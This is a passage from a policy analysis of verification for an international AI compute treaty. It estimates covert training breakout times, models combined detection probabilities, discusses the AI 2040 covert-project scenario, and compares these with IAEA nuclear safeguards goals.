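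A state can save even more by starting from an existing model. Developers have published the weights of many models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and these cannot be recalled. The draft treaty therefore sets a lower limit for further training of models that predate it, 10^23 FLOP, than for training new ones. A state with 20,000 hidden chips could reach that lower limit in three and a half hours. Even 16 H100s, which an owner could keep undeclared, would reach it in 73 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. The restriction on cluster size thus protects the limit for new models much better than the limit for existing ones.

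### What lengthens breakout

These training times are for a single run that succeeds. A real project would probably also need experiments to choose its methods and might have to restart after a failure. If that work took as much computing as the final run, a project with 20,000 chips would last 290 days instead of 145. Preparation could also lengthen the breakout time, to 510 days if a state spent a year acquiring chips and fitting out a building before the 145-day run. But a state can spread training over several sites, so it may not need to build one large data centre.

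The following probabilities assume a 50% chance of discovery per year and 60 days for confirmation and response.

| Covert project | Breakout time | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, one run | 29 days | 0% |
| 20,000 chips, one run, algorithms three times better | 48 days | 0% |
| 20,000 chips, one run | 145 days | 15% |
| 20,000 chips, with experiments and failures | 290 days | 35% |
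| 20,000 chips, with a year of preparation | 510 days | 57% |

A verifier should be careful about counting on the longer times, because the state might already have a building and could avoid many failures by copying published methods. It could also run small experiments openly on declared chips. Under the draft treaty, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, although the separate ban on research would still apply. If the state did most of the preparatory work this way, only the final run would have to be covert.

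How long a covert project takes also depends on the state's goal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If developers outside the agreement continued at that pace, a state that needed 10^26 FLOP to match them today might need 5 × 10^26 a year later, which would take two years with 20,000 chips. If the agreement stopped all other developers, the violator could get ahead with a much smaller run.

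A state that wanted a model far beyond existing ones would probably need sustained research, perhaps for years, which would give the verifier more time. AI could shorten the research by doing part of it. Tadepalli models this with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, conditions similar to those of a covert project that can't safely expand. In 49% of his simulations, progress eventually accelerates without additional chips or people. The share is 0% among the simulations where algorithms improve most slowly and 85% among those where they improve fastest. But his model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments. A covert project would be especially likely to face such shortages, so the simulations may overstate its chances of accelerating.

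### Comparison with nuclear breakout

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. The deal, which aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more, lengthened it by limiting the number of centrifuges Iran could operate and the amount of enriched uranium it could keep. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment programme, and in July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken said breakout would probably take one or two weeks.

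Negotiators could try to set a breakout time for AI by limiting chips. The example state could have no more than about 7,900 chips available for training if a run of 10^26 FLOP had to take at least a year, and only 79 if the run were 10^24 FLOP. With its declared stock of two million chips, it could openly leave the agreement and finish the 10^26 FLOP run in a day and a half, long before other states had agreed on a response.

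Scher and colleagues think that decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to let states keep using their chips under supervision, because this preserves the benefits of existing AI. Their draft would concentrate chips in declared sites, where other states could monitor and disable them more easily, and would allow caps on chip production to prevent stockpiling. It also lists remote shut-off mechanisms as a possible safeguard. Against an open violation, such measures would matter more than better detection would, because the violation would be obvious almost at once.

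The one-year aim for Iran also relied on inspectors noticing quickly if Iran began to enrich uranium for a bomb at a declared plant, which would have left most of the year for a response. The verifier of a compute agreement can't expect such early warning of a covert project, and secret nuclear programmes have sometimes escaped notice for years.

Nuclear breakout time is also easier to calculate than the time needed to train a dangerous model, because physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires and how much enrichment a centrifuge can do. Nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. The IAEA can set deadlines for detecting missing material according to how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon, but a compute verifier would have to keep revising its deadlines on much weaker evidence.

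The nuclear analogy no longer holds once the state has finished training its model. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and inspectors could measure what remained. A trained model is a set of files, and Shavit points out that a state could copy the weights of a forbidden model without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards. Running many copies would still take a lot of computing power, but no inspection could prove that the state had deleted every copy. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. A similar attack on a data centre could destroy the chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere.

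Even if other states stop a run before it finishes, they may gain only a short delay, because developers regularly save the weights during training. If other states shut down the 145-day run on day 100, the inspected state could already have saved the results of about 69% of the training. With another 20,000 hidden chips, it could resume from the saved weights and finish in 45 days.

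## Models of a whole covert project

The calculations so far assumed a yearly chance of discovering a covert project without explaining where that figure would come from. In practice, the verifier would have to combine evidence from satellite images, informants, purchase records and other imperfect sources into one estimate. The most comprehensive models also cover the project itself, from the first diverted chip to the point where it gives the state a decisive lead.

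### Combining detection methods

If several methods work independently, a violation escapes only when all of them miss it. With individual detection probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the combined probability is

P = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

If six methods each catch half of all violations, together they miss 0.5^6, or 1.6%, and catch 98%. Even if each caught only 20%, together they would catch 74%.

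If the methods are perfectly correlated, they all detect the same half of projects, and six are no better than one. The actual correlation is probably somewhere in between. Suppose one covert project in five is hidden so well that no method can detect it, and the methods succeed or fail independently on the rest. For each method to detect half of all projects, it must detect 62.5% of the detectable ones. Together, the six then detect nearly all of the detectable projects, or about 80% of the total. Adding more methods that miss the same hidden projects would never raise the figure above 80%.

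Methods can also complement each other. A state that builds underground to avoid satellites needs construction workers, who might reveal the project. Two methods that each catch half of all projects would together catch all of them if each caught exactly the ones the other missed. The combined detection probability therefore depends on how states would cheat, and researchers can't determine it by testing each method separately.

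False alarms add up in the same way. If each of six independent methods wrongly flags a compliant state 5% of the time, at least one will do so 26% of the time. A verifier that waited for two methods to agree would cut this to about 3%, but its detection probability would fall from 98% to 89%.

Many sources produce clues that are too weak to count as an alarm. The verifier can combine them by multiplying the odds of a covert project by the strength of each clue. Suppose it starts with a 5% chance that a state has a covert project, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then receives three clues, each four times as likely to appear if the project exists as if it doesn't. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 64 to 19, a probability of 77%. If all three came from the same informant, they count as one clue, and the probability is 17%.

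### Six approaches and how they could fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six verification approaches that they call "largely independent", and argue that a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. Three use devices: security features built into chips, network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

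They base this on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. They describe the effectiveness of all three people-based approaches as unclear, and many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested. A detection probability of 50% for each approach is therefore only an illustration.

Several of the approaches share weaknesses. Network taps and sensors both need a computing cluster, trusted by both sides, to analyse their recordings, so a state that secretly compromised the cluster could defeat both. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. A small, loyal staff would make both less effective and give foreign intelligence services fewer people to recruit.

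A network tap in a declared data centre records nothing about a covert project running on undeclared chips in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues envisage separate mechanisms within each approach for finding hidden sites. If the device-based mechanisms failed, only the people-based approaches would remain.

| Assumption about six methods that each catch half | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|
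| All six are independent | 98% |
| One project in five defeats all six | 80% |
| Devices catch nothing, people-based methods are independent | 88% |
| Devices catch nothing, whistleblowing and interviews fail together | 75% |
| All six fail together | 50% |

In the third and fourth rows, the devices still catch half of the violations on declared chips but none of the covert projects.

A state could also disable several approaches at once by expelling inspectors and disconnecting their equipment, though this would be conspicuous. Baker and colleagues point out that other states could presume that such a refusal indicates a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

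### The covert project in AI 2040

The most detailed model of a complete covert project accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group known for *AI 2027*. The plan in *AI 2040* would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement between the United States and China.

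The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries follow their incentives, including any incentive to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, also wrote some of the scenario, so his account is well informed but not independent. The model of covert projects therefore estimates what a cheating country could achieve against a capable verifier, and real governments may be less capable.

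In the scenario, the two governments first take control of new chips by sending auditors to the few companies that design them and the few factories that make them. They find existing chips by looking for very large data centres and tracing the manufacturers' customer records. They then move the chips to licensed sites, where each side can monitor what the other is running. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop.

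The supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing power China could hide from this process. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. In the July version, the model estimated that China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% (an 80% range) of the AI computing power that existed worldwide when the deal began without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

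In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100e. The projected world total at the start of 2029 is about 200 million H100e, roughly half of which are used for AI research and development. The projected total is ten times Epoch AI's estimate of sales up to the end of 2025, so the stock would have to more than double every year for three years.

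A state might also try to train on ordinary phones and computers, which no chip register would cover. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from the plan that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world. A government could hardly use that many devices in secret, and the largest successful decentralised training run so far was about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used AI chips. Diverted AI chips therefore look like the more serious threat.

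### What the 1.5% refers to

Alexander first reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of all existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden, but later concludes that the United States could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. The second claim covers far fewer chips. Judging by estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, about 9% of the world's AI computing power was in China at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, China would have about 18 million of the 200 million H100e in 2029.

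| Figure | Hidden chips, H100e | Share of world stock | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% of China's chips | 270,000 | 0.14% | 1.5% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 17% |
| Supplement's 80% range, July version | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 1% to 16% |
| Supplement's median, July version | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8% |
| Covert project in the story | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |

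The conversions are approximate because the supplement's percentages apply to the start of the deal, when the world's stock may not be exactly 200 million.

The supplement measures hidden chips as a share of the world's stock, and the top of its range, 1.4%, is close to Alexander's 1.5%. The 98.5% therefore seems to be the share of the world's chips that the verifier could account for in a bad outcome. At the top of the range, about one in six chips in China would be hidden, so the figure doesn't imply that the United States could account for 98.5% of the chips there.

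The group has edited parts of the scenario's website since its release, so later versions may give different numbers. The story's 500,000 chips are a third of the median that readers found in the supplement in July. An author said that the median did not yet account for detection, which may partly explain the gap.

The range combines data with a good deal of judgement. Customer records, factory capacity and past smuggling provide some evidence about how many chips could disappear. But nobody has observed a government diverting chips during treaty negotiations, or a joint American and Chinese audit trying to find them. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

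Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 was 3.3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. The supplement's range could still be right, because the smugglers had several years, an audit could still find many of their chips in commercial data centres, and the same chips would be only 0.3% of the scenario's stock in 2029. But the verifier would have to trace many chips whose customer records lead to the wrong country.

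### Catching the diversion and catching the project

The supplement's range depends on what happens while a state is diverting chips. At that stage the verifier can compare factory records, sales and deliveries to look for chips that never reached their customers. Once the chips are in a hidden building, the verifier has to look for other signs, such as the building's power supply, its staff and their communications.

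The AI Futures Project is less confident about this later stage. In its main scenario, the two countries are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have better lie detectors and can verify AI use without exposing secrets. Even without these inventions, the group thinks a project of 500,000 chips would very likely be discovered, though it is less sure of this. This is a judgement about technology and espionage over more than a decade, and there is no comparable record to test it against.

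"Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. A state could stay below it and still leave clues that make its rivals suspicious.

The two stages can be combined with the rule for independent methods. Suppose the verifier has a 50% chance of noticing the diversion and then a 10% chance each year of discovering the running project. If the project needs 13 years, the overall detection probability is

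1 − 0.5 × 0.9^13 ≈ 87%.

If the project needs only five years, the probability of detection is 70%. Both results assume that the stages are independent. A government that diverts chips skilfully is probably also good at hiding a data centre, so the true figures would be lower if 50% and 10% are averages over all governments. Either way, a longer project gives the verifier more chances to detect it.

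### Why the project would take more than a decade

A single training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 500,000 H100e about six days. The AI Futures Project instead estimates the time to a much more distant goal, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. In the scenario, that advantage comes from superintelligence. Alexander gives the group's estimate as somewhere beyond a decade. In the branch where China cheats, its covert project reaches the level of top human experts around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044.

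The pause takes full effect in early 2030, when the leading developers would otherwise have been about a year from superintelligence. One reader asked why a covert project would then need more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. Its 500,000 chips are half a percent of the 100 million that the world had been using for AI research and development.

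A simplified calculation, much cruder than the group's own model, shows how far this reply goes. Suppose the remaining work would have taken all 100 million chips a year. With 500,000 chips and no better algorithms, it would take 200 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the same chips accomplish g times as much a year later, and the time needed is

T = ln(1 + r × ln g) ÷ ln g,

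where r is the number of years the work would take with no improvement. The right-hand column of the table assumes that a single developer with a quarter of those 100 million chips could have done the work in a year, which makes r 50 instead of 200.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Work needs all research chips for a year | Work needs a quarter of them for a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 50 years |
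| 1.3 times | 15 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 8 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 4 years |
| 6 times | 3 years | 2.5 years |

In this calculation, a wait of 13 or 14 years corresponds to algorithms improving by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.35 a year. Most recent estimates of the actual rate are between a factor of two and a factor of six. The small number of hidden chips therefore can't explain the wait by itself. The algorithms available to the covert project would also have to improve much more slowly than algorithms do today.

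The number of hidden chips affects the wait less than the rate of yearly improvement does. With 500,000 chips and a 1.5-fold yearly improvement, the wait in the middle column is 11 years. Tripling the chips to 1.5 million shortens it to about eight years, while keeping 500,000 chips and raising the improvement to threefold shortens it to five.

Another reader thought the wait might be too short, because AI chips may mostly fail after about five years of use. If all 500,000 chips failed by then and the state could not replace them, the project in the middle column would finish only if algorithms improved about threefold a year. The reader wasn't sure whether the supplement accounted for this. Researchers could measure failure rates, unlike most of the other inputs, although a state could extend the life of its chips by running them less or by hiding spares.

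The dates of 2043 and 2044 come from a model, so they are only as reliable as its assumptions about how research turns into capability. Nobody has data on the last steps to superintelligence. According to the paper, covert projects would also be more worrying if the deal began after AI had fully automated coding. The scenario starts the deal about a year before that point.

### Algorithms that leak to the covert project

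The assumption of slow algorithmic progress has drawn the most criticism, partly because Plan A requires developers to publish all their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which neither country has to worry about the other cutting corners. Publication lets each side see what the other is working on, but it also lets a covert project read everything the rest of the world discovers.

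The scenario acknowledges this in a passage quoted in an outside critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* In the passage, researchers make progress on continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills on the job from relatively little data, and companies everywhere quickly notice. The scenario says the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects and that nobody could take it back.

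The AI Futures Project proposes getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a covert project can copy published ideas but can't duplicate a hundred million chips. The plan also favours algorithmic work that is difficult to transfer, such as large libraries of training exercises or software designed for particular hardware. Companies would have less reason to fund research because they couldn't keep their discoveries to themselves.

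Critics doubted that publication would discourage research this much, because the first company to use a new idea still has an advantage. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion said that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted much of this criticism on a podcast and agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

Another critic didn't expect regulation to slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training data set that makes its model smoother to use and seem slightly smarter. The paper is too vague for outsiders to reconstruct fully what the company did. By the time understaffed American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have probably copied something similar, and no government thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis. If algorithms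 would otherwise improve threefold a year, a slowdown by a factor of two would leave them improving about 1.7-fold a year. In the simplified calculation, the covert project would then need six to nine years instead of more than a decade.

A more radical objection is that someone may discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. The share of chips the verifier had traced would then hardly matter. Alexander concedes that if gradual progress eventually makes it possible to train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, agreements between states that don't trust each other will become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. One participant thought a sudden breakthrough unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that progress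 depends on scale, but it can't establish a share that high.

The critic who raised this objection wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, with security clearances and criminal penalties. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, was open to stricter rules given enough political support, but he worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Secrecy wouldn't solve the verification problem. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and either could run it in secret. Restrictions would help most against companies and smaller states, which are less likely to have a large covert project.

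### Fewer chips in the rest of the world

Some critics would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, destroying the factories, the machines they depend on, and many existing chips. Hidden chips would then be harder to replace, and algorithms would have to improve much more before a covert project could succeed. But the project would also face less competition. The AI Futures Project thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A, because the rest of the world would have vastly more. In a world that had stopped developing AI, the same chips might give a state the lead by 2040 if it had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient by then.

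The critic who proposed dismantling replied that a superior AI would be less useful in such a world. Under Plan A, a state could connect its secret AI to existing data centres, robots and drones. If the world had few of these, the state would have to build them, and other countries would probably notice. He estimated a more than 70% chance that espionage would uncover a covert project, and thought that the United States and China would be too afraid of AI to attempt one.

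The AI Futures Project doesn't consider the answer obvious. The critic's 70% is a personal judgement, and so is the group's view that a project of 500,000 chips would very likely be found. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is equally hard to detect under either plan, but the threat it poses differs between them. A verifier therefore needs to know what the rest of the world will be allowed to build before it can decide how small a diversion it needs to catch.

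## The numerical goals of nuclear safeguards

The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of 8 kg or more of plutonium within a month. It derived these numbers from the amount of material a state needs for one bomb and the time it needs to turn that material into bomb parts. A compute verifier could set goals for chips in the same way, but it would have to revise them far more often.

### From one bomb to a set of numbers

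The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a significant quantity. Its current safeguards glossary, from 2022, defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This includes material lost during processing, so it can be more than the amount that ends up in the bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state that started with 8 kg could lose a quarter of it and still have enough for a copy. The glossary distinguishes the significant quantity from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

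The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the plants it needs, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The conversion time excludes transporting the stolen material and final assembly of the bomb.

The IAEA sets its deadlines for detection to roughly match the conversion times. The 2001 edition of its glossary lists these deadlines as timeliness goals.

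| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Oxides, other compounds and scrap of either | as for the metal | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in irradiated fuel | as for the metal | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

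Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, and a state could use it in a bomb without enriching it further. Low-enriched uranium would need more enrichment, which leaves some of the uranium-235 behind in the waste. This is probably why the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is three times as large.

The timeliness goals are lenient compared with the conversion times. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, they equal the longest estimated conversion time, and for plutonium metal they far exceed it. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have its bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next inspection. The goals also leave no time for other states to confirm the violation and respond.

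### Which numbers are formal goals

Only some of these figures are formal goals. The IAEA's inspection goal at each facility has two components. The quantity component is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity or more between two stocktakings. The timeliness component is to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much all at once during the calendar year, so inspectors also visit between stocktakings.

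The conversion times are estimates used to help set the goals. The 2001 glossary listed the deadlines of one month, three months and one year as goals. The 2022 edition still ties the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals, but its chapter on safeguards approaches no longer lists these figures. In 2023, Baker still described the typical intervals between inspections as one, three or twelve months.

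Detection probabilities are planning values that inspectors put into a formula to decide how many items to check. The 2001 edition gave two levels, 90% for high and 20% for low, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. For the example state with 20,000 bad chips, inspectors would sample 230 chips at the high level, 69 at the medium level and 23 at the low level. If they returned every month and used the 20% level each time, a gap that stayed open for a year would have a 93% chance of discovery, but the chance of discovery within the first month would still be only 20%.

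The 2022 glossary adds that inspectors may not achieve the detection probability they choose. If they plan for 90% but recognise only half of the faulty items they examine, the actual probability is about 68%.

The limit on false alarms is also a planning value. The 2001 edition says the agency usually sets it at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example, so treating 5% as the agency's standard would be slightly out of date. In both editions, the limit is meant to keep down the number of discrepancies inspectors have to investigate.

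### Critics of the quantities and deadlines

The longest-running complaint about the significant quantities is that they are too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight, to 1 kg and about 3 kg respectively. According to Baker, critics have proposed reductions by factors ranging from two to eight.

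The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, attributes the difference to the two organisations' assumptions about the adversary. He also objects to the common description of the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. He argues that if a state can make a bomb with less, safeguards have a gap that governments should acknowledge and keep under review.

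The earlier example of a store with 100 containers of 2 kg each shows how far the chance of detection could fall if a state needs less material. Inspectors who open 44 containers have a 90% chance of catching a state that has emptied four of them. If the state needs only 4 kg and empties two, the chance falls to 69%, and inspectors would have to open 69 containers to get back to 90%. If it needs only 1 kg, half the contents of one container, inspectors would have to open 90.

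The agency's definition answers part of the criticism, since it describes an approximate amount that includes losses, not a minimum. Moore argues that the numbers haven't changed for more practical reasons. Halving the quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money, so any revision becomes a political dispute among its member states. According to Baker, its verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million. These constraints explain why the agency keeps the larger figure, but they don't reduce the danger of 4 kg of plutonium.

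The deadlines have attracted similar criticism, especially for enrichment plants. The one-year goal for low-enriched uranium assumes that a state would need months to enrich it further. Jones, in *Washington's Comprehensive Solution to Iran's Nuclear Program Destined to Be Neither*, argues that a commercial centrifuge plant can produce highly enriched uranium so quickly that timely detection is impossible. To address this problem, the IAEA inspects centrifuge halls at short notice at plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less. These unpredictable visits make misuse riskier, but they don't lengthen the time a state would need to produce highly enriched uranium once it had decided to do so.

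Another weakness is that the goal applies to each facility separately. A state that took 4 kg of plutonium from each of two plants would have a full significant quantity without having diverted that much from either.

### Judging the state as a whole

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA drew up the Safeguards Criteria, which specified what inspectors should do at each type of facility and how often. The agency assumed that any state might already have the means to turn diverted material into a bomb, whatever else it knew about that state, so two countries with the same kind of reactor and the same amount of fuel would get much the same inspections.

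This was predictable and looked fair, but it focused inspectors on declared sites. In the early 1990s, it emerged that Iraq had come close to building a bomb by using secret sites. The IAEA responded with a programme to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Over the following decade, it began to write a separate inspection plan for each state.

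For such a plan, the agency identifies the paths the state could take to acquire one significant quantity. In the glossary's example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The agency then sets targets along these paths, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. The old numbers still matter, but the required probability and the deadline can differ between states. Baker reports that the IAEA had written 62 of these plans by the end of 2017.

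Treating states differently could look like favouritism, so the agency uses only six kinds of factual information about each state, including its nuclear industry, the quality of its accounts and how well it cooperates. It analyses the paths a state could take to a nuclear weapon without judging whether the state intends to follow one.

If a state has accepted an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may eventually conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, provided it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities. The glossary gives no detection probability for this conclusion. Baker, too, applies the 90% standard only to declared facilities, because detection elsewhere can depend on espionage and other sources that are hard to quantify. A compute agreement that adopted the IAEA's 90% standard would therefore set no detection probability for covert projects.

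### A significant quantity of compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. It argues that the amount of compute affects what an AI system can do much as the amount of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb. By analogy, the significant quantity would be the smallest number of FLOP with which a state might be able to train a dangerous model. Nobody knows that number, so the figures used so far, 10^26 and 10^24 FLOP, will have to substitute for it.

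Inspectors can't look for missing FLOP, however, because a chip performs them only when it runs. They need a quantity in chips, which depends on how long the state is willing to train. At the speed assumed for the example state, 10^26 FLOP take about 2.9 million chip-days, so the verifier has to choose a conversion time before it can calculate a number of chips.

| Conversion time | Significant quantity for 10^26 FLOP | Significant quantity for 10^24 FLOP |
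|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 H100e | 960 H100e |
| 90 days | 32,000 H100e | 320 H100e |
| 1 year | 7,900 H100e | 79 H100e |

A state that diverts 80 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg can make more bombs, but the IAEA's conversion time for the first one is the same. With ten times as many chips, however, a state finishes its first model in about a tenth of the time. A verifier of chips would therefore need a shorter deadline for a larger diversion, rather than one quantity with one deadline.

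If confirming a violation takes 14 days and responding takes 60, as in the earlier example, the verifier has 291 days to discover that 7,900 chips are missing and 71 days to discover that 20,000 are. If more than about 39,000 chips are missing (2% of the example state's declared stock), training takes less than 74 days, and even immediate discovery comes too late. Above that level, the verifier has to make diversion impossible, or the other states have to respond faster.

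These deadlines count only the training time, following the IAEA's assumption that the state has prepared everything else. The verifier would assume that the state already had a hidden building with power and cooling and had tested its software on smaller runs. It could allow more time for unfinished chips, as the IAEA does for plutonium in irradiated fuel. For example, a stack of high-bandwidth memory can't train anything until a factory has packaged it with a processor.

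For declared chips that are already connected, the conversion time could be as short as a day and a half, which is too short for any schedule of visits. Scher and colleagues instead propose continuous verification on site, with chips switched off if inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden uses. They cite as a precedent the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. They would also allow limits on the chips' speed or memory bandwidth. A limit that cut training speed to a quarter would lengthen the conversion time from a day and a half to six days.

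Hidden chips would be harder to find than hidden plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nuclear material is radioactive and detectable at borders, while chips are not. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles left by past work with uranium. An emptied data centre would leave no comparable trace of what its chips had computed.

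The IAEA's state-level approach would be easier to apply to AI chips. A country without chip factories would have to smuggle in a significant quantity of chips, so the verifier could concentrate on its imports. The verifier would also need inspectors at the factories of any country that made its own chips. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each side might insist on identical inspections even if the analysis recommended different ones.

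### A quantity that shrinks every year

The IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, gave 25 kg and 75 kg of uranium-235 as the significant quantities for uranium, and these figures still apply. The agency has been able to keep them because the critical mass of a given design doesn't change. Critics point out that skilled designers can manage with less material, but even the harshest critics want only a one-time reduction by a factor of eight.

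A compute quantity would shrink to an eighth of its size in less than two years if algorithms improved threefold a year. The following table starts from 7,900 H100e, the quantity for 10^26 FLOP and a conversion time of one year. It assumes that the example state's stock stays at two million H100e and that the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection, with a 5% false alarm rate in the accounts.

| Years after signing | Significant quantity, H100e | Declared chips to sample | Largest tolerable accounting error |
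|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 580 | 0.14% |
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,700 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 880 | 5,200 | 0.015% |
| 3 | 290 | 15,600 | 0.005% |

After three years, the standard error of the accounts would have to be at most about 100 chips in two million. The significant quantity by then would be about 2,300 H100e if algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, and 37 H100e if they improved sixfold a year. The verifier would have to choose a significant quantity without knowing how fast algorithms were improving.

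Baker recommends updating compute thresholds as algorithms become more efficient, so that they continue to cover dangerous development. The IAEA's experience suggests that this will be difficult if every revision needs new money and a new political agreement. The parties could instead write an automatic yearly reduction into the treaty, which would apply unless they agreed to suspend it. The inspected state would object if algorithms stopped improving and it faced more inspections for no reason. But without automatic reductions, even a three-year delay in updating a compute threshold could make it useless.

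Regular revision would eventually make the quantity too small for any verifier to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the compute threshold falls. Preventing violations at declared facilities remains feasible for longer, because inspectors there monitor each chip individually. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* already expresses doubt that an agreement could rely mainly on searches for secret data centres. The verifier could keep a goal it could not meet, as the IAEA arguably does at large reprocessing plants, where accounting errors can hide many times 8 kg of plutonium. It would then need to tell governments how far its detection ability fell short, or they would mistake the goal for a measure of their safety.

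## The US standard of effective verification

The United States has judged its nuclear treaties with Moscow by whether verification is "effective", meaning that it would detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit. This standard contains no numbers, unlike the IAEA's goals, which are stated in kilograms, months and percentages. The United States would probably apply the same test to a compute treaty, since two-thirds of the Senate must approve any treaty.

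### From "adequate" to "effective"

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on long-range nuclear weapons in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). American officials said that verification had to be "adequate". *SALT II*, a statement on verification in the CIA's archive, starts from the principle that Americans did not trust the Soviets, but says it is an oversimplification to equate adequacy with the ability to detect the slightest violation.

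According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded in a report that some cheating might go undetected. But it maintained that the United States would discover any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance, and would do so early enough to respond.

Officials applied this reasoning when the United States lost two listening posts in Iran. The New York Times reported in April 1979 that Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected it to take about a year to regain the ability "to verify adequately". Brown suggested that the gap would not be decisive, arguing that the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty.

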